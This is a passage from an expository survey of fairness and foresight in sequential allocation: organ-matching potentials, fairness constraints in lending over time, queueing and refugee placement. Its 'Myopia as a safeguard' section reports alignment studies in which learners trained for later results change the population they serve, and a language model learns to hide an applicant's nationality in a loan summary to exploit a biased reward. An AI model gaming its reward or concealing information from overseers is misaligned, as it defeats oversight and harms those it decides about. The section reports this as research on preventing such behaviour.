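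Potentials can also cancel weights that a committee chose. One of FutureMatch's goals multiplies the value of a transplant by 1 + β if the patient is a child or highly sensitised, so these patients count double when β is 1. But if the two potentials in the formula add up to 0.5, the final weight is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. An ordinary patient whose transplant involves potentials of zero also has a weight of 1, so the stated advantage of 2 to 1 has disappeared.

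The main argument for potentials is that they separate goals from the means of reaching them. In Webster's example, an expert's goal is to increase the total number of matches, and the expert guesses that favouring highly sensitised patients will do this because they will be hard to match later. Dickerson and Sandholm say that, in their experience, people are bad at choosing the means, so experts using FutureMatch specify only the goal.

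Points tables already contain such guesses. For example, OPTN's 500 points for kidney patients with an AB donor presumably reflect how few people can use that donor's kidney, not a belief that these patients deserve more. A learned potential can replace these guesses with estimates from data. It may also reduce the efficiency lost to fairness. When Dickerson and Sandholm gave FutureMatch goals that enforced equity, it still did better on the efficiency goal than myopic matching optimized for efficiency alone.

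One argument against potentials is that they are averages. An AB patient may have antibodies that rule out most donors, and a potential based only on blood type would lower that patient's priority because of hearts they could never use. Even when the average is right, the patient who waits takes a risk to improve the overall outcome, and the training doesn't require the algorithm to compensate that patient later.

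Potentials also serve whatever goal the designers set. If that goal is life years, they will not protect patients who would gain fewer years, however long those patients have waited. Webster concludes that marginalised patients need explicit extra weight even when the system uses potentials, because the system otherwise favours everyone else.

The lack of openness is more serious for some kinds of potential than for others. With the 34-input network, a patient's score can change because other people have joined the list, so patients could not look up where they stand in a published table. The simple version uses four blood-type numbers, which could be printed next to the other points, where patients and doctors could see and challenge them. In the 2026 simulations, choosing the simple version would have given up about 5 life years a month out of 3,302.

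### Myopia as a safeguard

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have a reason to prefer myopic policies. A system trained with rewards for later results can gain by changing the population it will serve. For example, a lending algorithm rewarded for its average profit per application might reject a reliable applicant from a poor district because rejections discourage the neighbours from applying, which raises the average quality of future applications. A myopic algorithm would approve the loan, since the effect on the neighbours would not count towards its reward.

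*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this incentive can return even when designers try to exclude it. In its experiments, learning algorithms repeatedly chose between an action with a larger immediate reward and one with a smaller reward that improved the next round. A myopic learner should always take the larger immediate reward. The researchers then added an outer training loop that repeatedly copied the most successful learners and dropped the least successful. Some learners began to give up immediate reward for later gains, because the outer loop selected them on their results over many rounds.

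In a simulated recommendation service, this kind of training improved performance partly by changing the users the system served. To prevent this, the researchers kept moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner did not benefit from the changes it had caused. The learners then passed the tests.

Systems that use potentials have an outer loop too. The program that ranks the patients is myopic, but SMAC keeps whichever potentials produce the best total over months of simulated decisions. In the heart studies, the simulations rely on historical data, so the potentials can change who is still on the list but not who joins it. A programme that kept adjusting its potentials to live results would lose this limit on what the tuning can exploit. If hospitals stopped referring patients who were unlikely to get a heart, for instance, the adjustments could favour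 potentials that discourage such referrals.

In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep foresight while limiting this incentive. An overseer scores each action by how good its consequences are likely to be. Training rewards the action for that score alone, regardless of what happens afterwards.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model summarised each loan application and then made a decision from the summary. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, but the reward for the final decision was biased in a way that made nationality useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits earlier steps for later rewards, taught the model to hide that information in the summary. MONA did not, because it didn't credit the summary for the later decision's reward. The disadvantage is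 that the system can only be as far-sighted as its overseer. If an action would turn out well but the overseer doesn't expect it to, training will discourage it.

If a committee reviews a short table of potentials and then keeps it fixed, the method resembles MONA, because people approve the estimates of future value before the algorithm uses them. If a programme continually retrains the potentials on its own results, the method is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

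The heart studies and the alignment studies test different things. The heart studies found small gains from foresight, in simulations where neither hospitals nor patients react to the policy. The alignment studies found that rewarding later results can produce harmful strategies, but in small artificial settings, none involving organs. A policy defined by four blood-type numbers has little capacity to represent such a strategy, while a large network trained on live outcomes has much more.

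## Checking fairness rules when decisions change the population

Giving someone an organ changes who is left in the pool. Giving someone a loan also changes that person's creditworthiness, which rises if they repay and falls if they default. This complicates the use of fairness constraints, which require some statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. A bank can satisfy such a constraint in every round of lending and still widen the gap in creditworthiness between the groups.

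### Two rules for a single round

Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay (the true positive rate).

Say a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 80 applicants in group X would repay but only 50 in group Y. It approves 60 X applicants, 56 of whom would repay. Under demographic parity, it must also approve 60 Y applicants, at least ten of whom will default. Under equal opportunity, it must approve 35 of the 50 Y applicants who would repay, the same 70% as in group X. The bank can't know who would repay, so it estimates this from credit scores.

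### When a loan lowers a borrower's score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out what one round of lending does to a group's average credit score. In their experiment, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, while rejected applicants keep the score they had. A borrower whose chance of repaying is ρ can therefore expect a change of

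75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

points. Someone with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, and someone with a 60% chance loses 15. The borrower's break-even point is two-thirds.

The bank also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only from applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Applicants whose chance is between two-thirds and 80% would benefit from a loan that loses the bank money. The model assumes that the bank's break-even point is always the higher one, since a default can lose the whole loan while repayment earns only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, although it may raise the score less than it could.

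The outcome curve plots this average change against the share of the group that gets loans. The table shows one for an invented group A of 100 people, 20 at each level of risk. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default, and lends to the safest applicants first.

| Chance of repaying | Borrower's expected change | Bank's expected profit | Share of group A with loans, down to this level | Average change across group A |
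|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | −15.0 | −1.0 | 60% | +9.0 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 | 80% | +1.5 |
| 40% | −60.0 | −2.0 | 100% | −10.5 |

The curve rises until the next borrower's chance of repaying falls below two-thirds, and then it drops. Lending past the peak hurts the extra borrowers, but the group's average score still improves as long as the safer borrowers gain more than the riskier ones lose. Here the average change reaches zero when 82.5% of the group has loans, a point Liu and colleagues call stagnation. Beyond that the average score declines, which they call active harm. They also define relative harm, in which the group does worse than it would if the bank only maximised profit. Such a bank would lend to 20% of the group here, for an average gain of 10.5 points, so relative harm begins at 50%.

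### When parity goes too far

Whether demographic parity helps group A depends partly on the size of group B. Suppose B has 900 members, of whom 90% have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest a 40% chance. Each loan to a reliable B member earns the bank 0.75 units. Each percentage point added to the shared approval rate, up to 90%, means nine more loans in B, earning 6.75 units, and one more in A, losing at most 2. The bank therefore lends to 90% of both groups, and A's average score falls by 4.5 points.

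If group B had only 100 members, each percentage point would earn 0.75 units in B. That covers the loss on A's 70% borrowers but not on its 60% borrowers, so the bank would stop at 40%. Group A has the same members in both cases, but here its average would rise by 12 points, the most it can gain. A small group is more exposed to harm from parity because the bank can more easily cover the losses on loans its members can't repay.

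Equal opportunity would do no better with the large group B. B's reliable borrowers make up about 96% of the B members who would repay, so the bank would have to lend to about 93% of A to reach the same share of A's repayers. Liu and colleagues prove that neither rule is better in every setting. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If a few of that group's members are very reliable and the rest hardly ever repay, a profit-maximising bank already lends to nearly all of the group's repayers, and the rule may require it to lower that share to match the other group's.

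Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm. At that ratio the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends less to everyone, and parity requires fewer risky loans.

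A fairness constraint is also easier to justify if the bank underestimates a group's scores, because the bank then rejects people who would repay. A rule that makes it lend more to that group is more likely to reach borrowers whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

### Equal every year, unequal overall

Liu and colleagues followed only one round of loans. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes how D'Amour and others simulated the same lending problem over many rounds. They found that equal true positive rates in every round don't produce equal rates over the whole simulation.

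This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears in the total. For example, a bank might approve 90% of the applicants who would repay in each group one year and 50% the next. If group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 200 in the second, the bank approves 190 of 300, or 63%. If group B has 200 and then 100, the bank approves 230 of 300, or 77%. Group B's overall rate is higher because more of its applicants who would repay applied in the first year, when the approval rate was higher.

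An auditor could therefore pass the bank every year and fail it over two years, using the same statistic. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) defines fairness separately for checks made at the end of a process, at regular intervals and after every decision. A rule checked after every decision can be impossible to satisfy when goods are indivisible, because the first kidney must go to one person.

### Who stays qualified in the long run

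*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) examines where repeated decisions eventually lead. In the model, each person is either qualified or not. In lending, for example, being qualified means being able to repay. A bank sees only an imperfect signal of this, such as a credit score, and approves everyone above a cut-off. It chooses the cut-off that maximises the current round's profit, subject to a fairness constraint. Each person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the bank approved them.

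Let α be the share of a group that is qualified. If g₁ is the chance that a qualified member stays qualified and g₀ the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified, then

next round's α = g₁α + g₀(1 − α)

and the share stops changing when α = g₀ / (g₀ + 1 − g₁). Both chances depend on the bank's decisions, which can work in two directions. Approval may give people a "leg-up", as when a loan pays for training. It may also weaken their motivation to become or remain qualified.

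These invented figures show how much it matters whether approval raises or lowers a person's chance of being qualified later. In the "leg-up" case, 90% of qualified people stay qualified if approved and 70% if rejected, while 30% of unqualified people become qualified if approved and 10% if rejected. In the "lack of motivation" case, the approval and rejection figures are swapped.

| Bank approves | Long-run share qualified, leg-up | Long-run share qualified, lack of motivation |
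|---|---|---|
| 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people | 50% | 50% |
| 90% of qualified and 40% of unqualified people | 60% | 44% |

(In the full model the bank also resets its cut-off as the shares change, which makes the calculation harder but leaves the basic effect in place.)

A constraint that makes the bank approve more of the disadvantaged group can therefore raise or lower that group's long-run qualification. Zhang and colleagues proved several versions of this for cases in which only one long-run outcome is possible:

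- If scores reflect qualification equally well in both groups, but the groups respond differently to decisions, both constraints narrow the long-run gap (or at least don't widen it) when the leg-up effect dominates. When lack of motivation dominates, they widen it or leave it unchanged. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.
- If the groups respond in the same way but unqualified members of one group tend to have lower scores, equal opportunity narrows the gap, provided that the leg-up effect dominates and good loans are profitable enough. Demographic parity may narrow it or reverse it.
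- If the groups would have become equally qualified without any constraint, imposing one makes them unequal whenever their scores reflect qualification differently.

Choosing better cut-offs has limits too. In the leg-up example, 25% of the group ends up qualified if nobody is approved, and 75% if everybody is. If the other group's share never falls below 80%, no lending policy can make the two shares equal. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing how people respond to decisions, for instance by supporting borrowers or rejected applicants. In their model, any increase in people's chances of becoming or staying qualified raises the long-run qualified share.

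They also ran simulations with the 2003 credit data, assuming a leg-up. Demographic parity generally produced more equal long-run repayment rates than equal opportunity did, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment on the same data, demographic parity was the rule that caused harm. The studies measure different outcomes over different periods, and they also make different assumptions about marginal borrowers. Liu and colleagues assume that a loan to someone unlikely to repay lowers their score on average, while under the leg-up assumption it makes them more likely to repay in future.

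Groups that reach equality once may not stay equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models groups with no built-in advantage over each other. In that model, chance alone opens a temporary gap between them, and a very small advantage from social networks can make the gap persist. An official who removed a fairness constraint as soon as the groups' statistics matched could therefore soon see a gap return.

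### Fairness over a whole sequence of decisions

Another approach is to apply the constraint to the whole future instead of to each round. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) did this in *Fairness with Dynamics* with a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states after an action, and a reward for each action.

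In the lending example, the state is the bank's current estimate of an applicant's reliability, stored as two running totals. A repaid loan adds 1 to the first total and a default adds 1 to the second. A rejection can also increase the second, because the applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay. The bank's reward is its risk-adjusted profit. The applicant's separate reward is 1 for receiving a loan and 0 otherwise.

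Demographic parity then requires the two groups to have the same average applicant reward over time, with each later round counting for less. If group A's approval rate in round t is aₜ, the quantity to equalise is

(1 − γ)(a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.5, the first round has half the total weight. A bank that approves 50% of group B in every round, but 40% of group A in the first round and 60% in all later ones, satisfies the rule exactly. Yet the groups' approval rates differ in every round and never converge. A value of γ closer to 1 gives the later rounds more weight, so whoever chooses γ also decides how much a temporary disadvantage can offset a permanent advantage.

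When the numbers of states and actions are finite and nobody changes group, a linear program can find the most profitable fair policy. It solves for how often, with discounting, the bank takes each action in each state. The best fair policy may have to choose some actions at random, whereas without the fairness constraint at least one best policy involves no randomness. For some definitions of the applicant's reward, no fair policy exists. In simulations, an algorithm that ignored the effects of its own decisions learned unfair policies, and one that guarded against every possible effect was fair but performed poorly.

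All this requires knowing how decisions change people, or learning it safely. The choice of statistic in the long-run objective also matters. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained lending algorithms to maximise long-run profit with different fairness terms. In their simulator, borrowers who repay become wealthier, and people who are repeatedly rejected gradually stop applying.

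One version penalised differences in true positive rates between groups. The penalty's weight rose while the rates differed and shrank once they matched. The algorithm met the requirement early, and from then on the penalty had no effect and it behaved like an ordinary profit maximiser. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The true positive rate leaves out people who no longer apply, so the rule can remain satisfied while fewer and fewer of a group's members take part.

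A version that penalised the difference in average wealth closed the wealth gap, lent to nearly everyone and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. But the simulator favours generous lending, because a borrower who defaults ends up no poorer. In Liu and colleagues' model, the same generosity could cause a group active harm. The experiment gives good reason to distrust using a one-round statistic in a long-run objective, but weaker reason to think that wealth parity would work as well with real debts.

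### Does fairness cost less in the long run?

If lending can make people more creditworthy, a bank may recover some of what a fairness rule costs it. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, studied this with a rule that limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the bank's decisions. The price of fairness is the share of the bank's maximum profit that it gives up, in the worst case, to follow the rule.

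In a single round, the fairness rule can cost the bank nearly 100% of its profit, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same average score, and the only applicants worth lending to are ten members of group A, all certain to repay. Each loan would raise the borrower's score by 75 points, so lending to all ten would raise A's average by 0.75 points. If the rule allows a gap of only 0.075 points between the groups' averages, the bank can lend to just one of the ten and loses 90% of its profit, without benefiting anyone in the other group.

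Over many rounds, the bank can instead lend to everyone whose score a loan would raise on average, including people who lose it money at first. With the earlier numbers, the applicants who lose it money at first would be those between two-thirds and 80%. Their scores tend to rise until most of these applicants reach the maximum score and become as profitable as anyone else. Jabbari and Wang proved that the price of fairness then falls to nearly zero as the number of rounds grows.

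Both versions of the theorem have demanding conditions. In one, everyone the bank invests in must already be almost certain to repay, which excludes an applicant with a 70% chance. The other drops that condition but requires the bank to observe many loans to each person before updating their score. With gains of 75 points, losses of 150 points, and 100 rounds, the formula requires more than 5,000 loans per person per round. In both versions, the bank never lends to people whom a loan would hurt on average, so the permitted gap must be wide enough to leave them out.

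The simulations are more encouraging than the theorems. With a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a myopic policy or either of two policies with explicit fairness constraints. However, the simulated repayment probabilities violated one of the theorem's assumptions, and a bank would need enough capital to survive the early losses.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found that a bank can benefit after a single round. They considered banks that minimise

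(1 − λ) × the bank's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight on fairness. They then let the first round of decisions change people's scores and applied the same cut-offs again.

The bank's gain comes from applicants near its break-even point. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs five, the bank breaks even on average when an applicant has a five-sixths chance of repaying. But suppose that repaying raises this applicant's chance to 90%. The next loan is then worth 0.4 units on average, while after a default the bank can refuse to lend again. The first loan therefore brings an expected future gain of about 0.33 units, which the bank gives up if it rejects the applicant.

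The result depends on how the bank measures unfairness. A "Rawlsian" measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the rejection rate of the group that fares worse. Lowering it never requires the bank to reject more people from the other group. Valdrighi and colleagues tested this measure on the 2003 credit data, with 150 points lost on default and 50 on rejection. In every case, when the fairness weight was small, some larger weight would have served both the bank and the worse-off group at least as well, and one of them better.

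| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are too small | Cut-off score for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | 550 |

Without any weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases.

Demographic parity, by contrast, measures the difference between the groups' rejection rates, which a bank can also reduce by rejecting more white applicants. In one simulation, the bank raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. They made up 88% of the population, so the lost business outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the bank did best when it gave fairness no weight.

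A gain for the bank doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. In an extreme test, repaying a loan didn't raise a borrower's score, but defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. A bank that measured its success by the accuracy of its decisions appeared to improve as it lent to more Black applicants, even though their average chance of repaying had fallen, because those who defaulted became easier to reject correctly. A bank that counted only profits and losses on actual loans showed no such improvement.

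### How much the models can settle

Most of this evidence comes from deliberately simple models. Liu, Zhang, Valdrighi, Jabbari and their co-authors all used the 2003 credit data, so their experiments aren't four independent tests. The data supply the starting scores and, in most of the studies, the repayment rates. The researchers assumed how a loan or a rejection changes someone's prospects, which is the part that matters most here.

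Small changes to those assumptions can reverse a conclusion. Liu and colleagues treat rejection as harmless, but Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulations subtract 50 points for it. If a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, a loan is better for them on average than a rejection when their chance of repaying is above 67% in the first model, but above 44% in the second. Many loans that count as harmful in the first model are therefore helpful in the second. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending and other systems over time, acknowledges that its results are only as valid as its model of the environment.

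Field data could narrow the range of plausible assumptions, but Palit and colleagues explain why suitable data are hard to get. An ordinary credit dataset records what happened under one lending rule, not how people would have responded to another or whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A live experiment could measure both, but measuring long-term harm would mean using rules that the bank expects to hurt people, which is hard to defend ethically and may break fair-lending law.

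Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending which found that training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. This supports the idea that help after approval can create a leg-up, but it doesn't test a fairness constraint. A bank could learn more by using its own records to compare the outcomes, several years later, of otherwise similar applicants who fell just above and just below its cut-off. That would estimate the effect of a loan on marginal borrowers, who are the most likely to be affected by a fairness rule.

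One plausible counterexample from a simple model is enough to refute the claim that equal approval rates always help a disadvantaged group. But such a model can't show that requiring equal rates harms borrowers at a particular bank. To determine that, the bank would need to know its own break-even point, the borrowers' break-even point and how far the requirement would move its cut-offs.

The results also don't transfer directly to organs. Valdrighi and colleagues note that in medicine a failed treatment may leave a patient no worse off, while going without treatment lets the illness progress. A group could then hardly receive too many treatments. But the banks in these models can make as many loans as they like, and Jabbari and Wang list limited resources among the things their model leaves out. When kidneys are scarce, approving one more patient from one group keeps someone else waiting,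 so a fairness rule harms the patient left waiting instead of reducing a bank's profits.

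## Working back from the intended outcome to the weights

A committee usually starts with an outcome in mind, such as making children twice as likely as adults to get a kidney, and needs to find the weights that will produce it. This reverses the calculations so far, which started with the weights and worked out who gets what. The committee has to state the outcome as a number, check that some set of weights can reach it, and then solve for those weights. Because supply and arrivals change, it must also decide whether to let the weights change.

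### The lottery in reverse

In the two-group lottery, doubling A's weight made its members only 1.33 times as likely as B members to get one of 117 units a year. Suppose the committee wants them to be twice as likely. Each group has 100 arrivals a year and every unit goes to someone, so the shares a and b that get a unit must satisfy

100a + 100b = 117 and a = 2b

This gives 78% for A and 39% for B. A group's odds of getting a unit, meaning the share that gets one divided by the share that doesn't, equal the rate at which its members win divided by the rate at which they leave. Both groups leave at the same rate here, so the weight A needs is the ratio of their odds:

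weight = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)] = (0.78 / 0.22) / (0.39 / 0.61) ≈ 5.5

If A members left twice as fast as B members, the weight would have to be 11.

| Units a year | A served | B served | Weight needed for a ratio of 2 | Ratio if the weight stays at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 17% | 9% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 117 | 78% | 39% | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 140 | 93% | 47% | 16 | 1.6 |

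Above 150 units a year, no weight can produce a ratio of 2, because A members would have to receive more than 100 units and there are only 100 of them. The practical limit is about 147, since roughly 2% of A members leave before the next unit arrives even if they have absolute priority. At 169 units, absolute priority produces a ratio of only about 1.4. The committee could still reach 2 by discarding units that B members could have used, but that would help nobody.

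The weight also becomes very sensitive to supply near the limit. A 20% rise in supply, from 117 units to 140, nearly triples the weight, so a modest error in forecasting supply leads to a large error in the weight.

The ratio of shares multiplied by the ratio of stays equals the weight, so a share ratio of 2 at 117 units also means that B members stay in the pool 2.75 times as long as A members. A committee that objects to this difference has to give up some of the advantage in shares.

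A reasonable-sounding target can still miss what the committee cares about. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) studies a truck that delivers food to a series of sites before anyone knows how much the later ones will need. It compares two objectives, both meant to raise the smallest fraction of demand met at any site. A better score on either objective did not always shrink the gap between the best- and worst-supplied sites. The paper recommends one objective for a single relief operation and the other for weekly deliveries.

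### Mapping what is achievable

*The achievable region method in the optimal control of queueing systems* (Bertsimas, 1995) surveys a general way to work back from outcomes to a policy. The planner first describes every combination of outcomes that a policy could produce, then picks the best one, and finally looks for a policy that produces it.

For queues in which everyone gets served, Kleinrock's conservation law largely determines which combinations of average waits are achievable. Suppose a clerk serves two classes of customer, each taking up 40% of the clerk's time, and a new arrival waits six minutes on average for the clerk to finish with the current customer. The law then fixes the sum of the two classes' average waits at 60 minutes. Giving one class absolute priority results in average waits of 10 minutes for that class and 50 for the other, so the clerk can achieve waits of 15 and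 45 minutes but not 5 and 55.

To get average waits of 15 and 45 minutes, the clerk can mix the two extreme rules. Each time the queue empties, the clerk randomly picks which class gets absolute priority until it empties again, choosing class 1 with probability 7/8 and class 2 with probability 1/8. Class 1 then waits an average of 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 50 = 15 minutes. According to *Delay and Power-Optimal Control in Multi-Class Queueing Systems* (2011), mixtures of strict priority orders can reach every achievable combination of average waits, for any number of classes.

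The clerk could also produce the same averages with a weighted lottery in which class 1's weight is seven times class 2's. Another option is a head start, where the clerk serves whoever arrived first but treats class 1 customers as if they had arrived a fixed number of minutes earlier. Gupta and colleagues proved that, with two classes, a head start is as flexible as a lottery. A committee can therefore choose between them on other grounds, and a head start is probably easier to explain.

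With ten classes, a target can be checked against the conservation law and 1,022 other conditions, without going through the roughly 3.6 million strict priority orders. There is one condition for each group of some but not all classes. Each condition is that the group's total of load times wait can't be lower than it would be if the whole group had absolute priority. *Linear Optimization over a Polymatroid with Side Constraints* (2008) uses this structure to find the best achievable outcome and then a scheduling rule that delivers it.

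A committee with no exact target can instead minimize the largest weighted wait, a problem that *A Game Theoretic Approach to a Problem in Polymatroid Maximization* (2021) covers. If a minute of class 1's time counts three times as much as a minute of class 2's, the waits in the clerk's case are again 15 minutes for class 1 and 45 for class 2. If both count equally, each class waits 30 minutes, as it would under first come first served.

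The planner needs to know how often each class arrives and the average and variability of service times. The conservation law also requires that nobody leaves unserved, so it does not apply to organ waiting lists. The two-group lottery has a simpler constraint, which is that the number of people served equals the number of units. With 117 units, the possible outcomes range from serving 96% of A and 21% of B, under absolute priority for A, to serving 21% of A and 96% of B, under absolute priority for B.

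Outcomes at the edge of a region may need infinite weights. *Achievable Performance in Product-Form Networks* (2012), a paper on communication networks, therefore counts a target as achievable only if finite settings can reach it, and proves that finite settings can reach every point strictly inside the region.

### Prices that correct themselves

Often nobody knows the arrival rates in advance. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse a method that learns as it goes, for a fixed stock that has to last for a known number of requests. It keeps a shadow price, an estimate of what a unit would be worth to later requests. (A potential is a similar estimate, but it belongs to a person in the pool rather than to the resource.) The algorithm serves a request if its value exceeds the price, and then updates the price:

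new price = old price + step × (units just used − units budgeted per request)

The price never goes below zero. Suppose an office scores 100 applications from 0 to 10 and has 50 grants to give, so its budget is half a grant per application. With a step of 2, each grant raises the price by 1 and each refusal lowers it by 1.

| Application | Score | Price | Decision | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
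| 1 | 7 | 4 | Grant | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Grant | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Refuse | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | Refuse | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Grant | 5 |

If the office spends too fast, the price rises until spending slows. Balseiro and colleagues proved that this stops the stock from running out much too early, whatever order the requests come in. A real programme would use much smaller steps, so that one decision hardly moves the price.

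The method requires only the size of the stock and the number of requests, not a forecast. If requests keep coming from the same unknown distribution, the loss compared with perfect hindsight grows with the square root of the number of requests. Quadrupling the requests therefore doubles the total loss but halves the loss per request. If the requests can follow any pattern, the method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

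*Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) adds fairness to the objective. To protect a group, the planner creates an imaginary resource that counts what the group has received and gives that resource its own price. The price can be negative, which makes it a bonus. In tests on internet advertising, the method made the allocation much fairer but slightly reduced clicks.

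Neither model fits an organ waiting list well, because a refused request never comes back in them and nothing replenishes the stock.

### Keeping count of what a group is owed

A deficit counter applies nearly the same arithmetic to a promise. After each decision,

new debt = old debt + amount due − amount received

again with a minimum of zero. The algorithm adds some multiple of the debt to the scores of the group's members.

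For a ratio of 2 with equal arrivals, A is due two-thirds of every unit. If B members receive three units in a row, the debt to A reaches 2 units. At three points per unit of debt, A members get six extra points at the next decision. Nobody has to forecast the supply, because A's share is two-thirds whether there are 26 units a year or 117. The share must change with arrivals, though, and if A's arrivals tripled, a ratio of 2 would require giving A six-sevenths of the units.

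The theory behind such counters comes from communication networks, where a scheduling policy called MaxWeight favours the longest queues. *Asymptotically Tight Steady-State Queue Length Bounds Implied By Drift Conditions* (2011) includes the standard result that MaxWeight keeps average queue lengths bounded if the arriving work is strictly within the system's capacity, and that no policy can if the work exceeds it. A debt behaves like a queue of promised units, so if the promises are achievable with a little to spare, a similar policy can keep the debts bounded, and each group's average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

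If a group's debt keeps growing, its target is out of reach. At 169 units a year, A would be due about 113 units, but only 100 of its members arrive each year, so its debt would grow by about 14 a year even under absolute priority. A programme should watch for this, because a debt that keeps growing gives the group absolute priority even if nobody decided it should have it.

### Minimum outcomes for groups of refugees

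Resettlement agencies assign refugees one case at a time to towns with limited places, and some use algorithms that predict each person's chance of finding a job in each town. Maximising total employment can leave whole groups with the worst towns. In *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023) solved for weights in advance.

In one of the paper's examples, two towns have 50 places each, and groups A and B have 50 members each. Members of A have a 90% chance of finding a job in town 1 and a 70% chance in town 2, while members of B have a 20% chance in town 1 and a 10% chance in town 2. Sending all of A to town 1 and all of B to town 2 produces the most jobs, 50 on average, but gives B an employment rate of 10%, compared with 15% under random placement.

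Suppose a policy maker sets that 15% as B's minimum. Half of B must then go to town 1, and the expected total falls to 47.5 jobs. A place in town 1 adds 0.2 jobs if it goes to an A member and 0.1 if it goes to a B member, so B's scores need a multiplier of 2 to compete equally. In general, the algorithm sends each person to the town with the highest

group's multiplier × chance of a job − price of the town

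The researchers calculate the multipliers and prices from the expected arrivals and keep them fixed for the whole period. Policy makers may choose any minimum for each group, as long as a planner with perfect hindsight could have met all the minimums together.

The tests used samples drawn from 2016 arrivals, 1,175 cases in the United States and 1,543 in the Netherlands, and three ways of setting the minimums. When groups were defined by age or education in the Netherlands, the worst-off group got at least 91% of its minimum on average. The algorithm that ignored groups sometimes left the worst-off group with less than half of its minimum.

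Fixed multipliers worked less well for the American data, which had 26 groups by country of origin, including one with a single member. The researchers built a second version for such cases. It reserves some places and sends each member of a group to the best available town until the group seems likely to meet its minimum. With this version, the worst-off group got at least 92% of its minimum on average.

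Neither version reduced employment much. Predicted employment was 95% to 99% of the maximum possible with perfect foresight, compared with 98% to 99% for the algorithm that ignored groups. Random placement achieved 46% of that maximum in the Netherlands and 67% in the United States. These figures are based on the assumption that the predicted chances of employment are exact, so errors in the predictions could leave a group further below its minimum than it was in the tests.

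A target that is feasible in hindsight may be impossible to reach without knowing the future. Freund and colleagues proved this for one of their rules, which sets every group's minimum at the highest level that all groups could reach together. In some settings, no algorithm can reliably come close to both that minimum and the best total.

### Equal chances in a kidney exchange

Some targets concern individuals rather than groups. A leximin rule makes the lowest chance of being matched as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Suppose pair 2 can either swap with pair 1 or form a three-way cycle with pairs 3 and 4. Always choosing the cycle gives three transplants but leaves pair 1 with no chance. Under leximin, a coin toss decides between the two options, so every pair has at least a 50% chance, but the average falls to 2.5 transplants. A programme that must maximise the number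 of transplants can use leximin only to choose among options that tie for the largest total.

Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, tested leximin in that limited role. Leximin chose at random among the exchanges with the highest total weight, using the fairest possible probabilities. They compared it with accepting whatever the optimisation software returned, and with shuffling the software's input before each run. They simulated 25 monthly batches of 200 patient-donor pairs from American data, in 30 different orders, using OPTN's weights.

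| Method, two-way swaps only | Pairs matched | Mean wait, in months | Wait exceeded by one matched pair in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's own choice | 1,243.5 | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Shuffled input | 1,243.5 | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Leximin | 1,243.4 | 3.52 | 10.43 |

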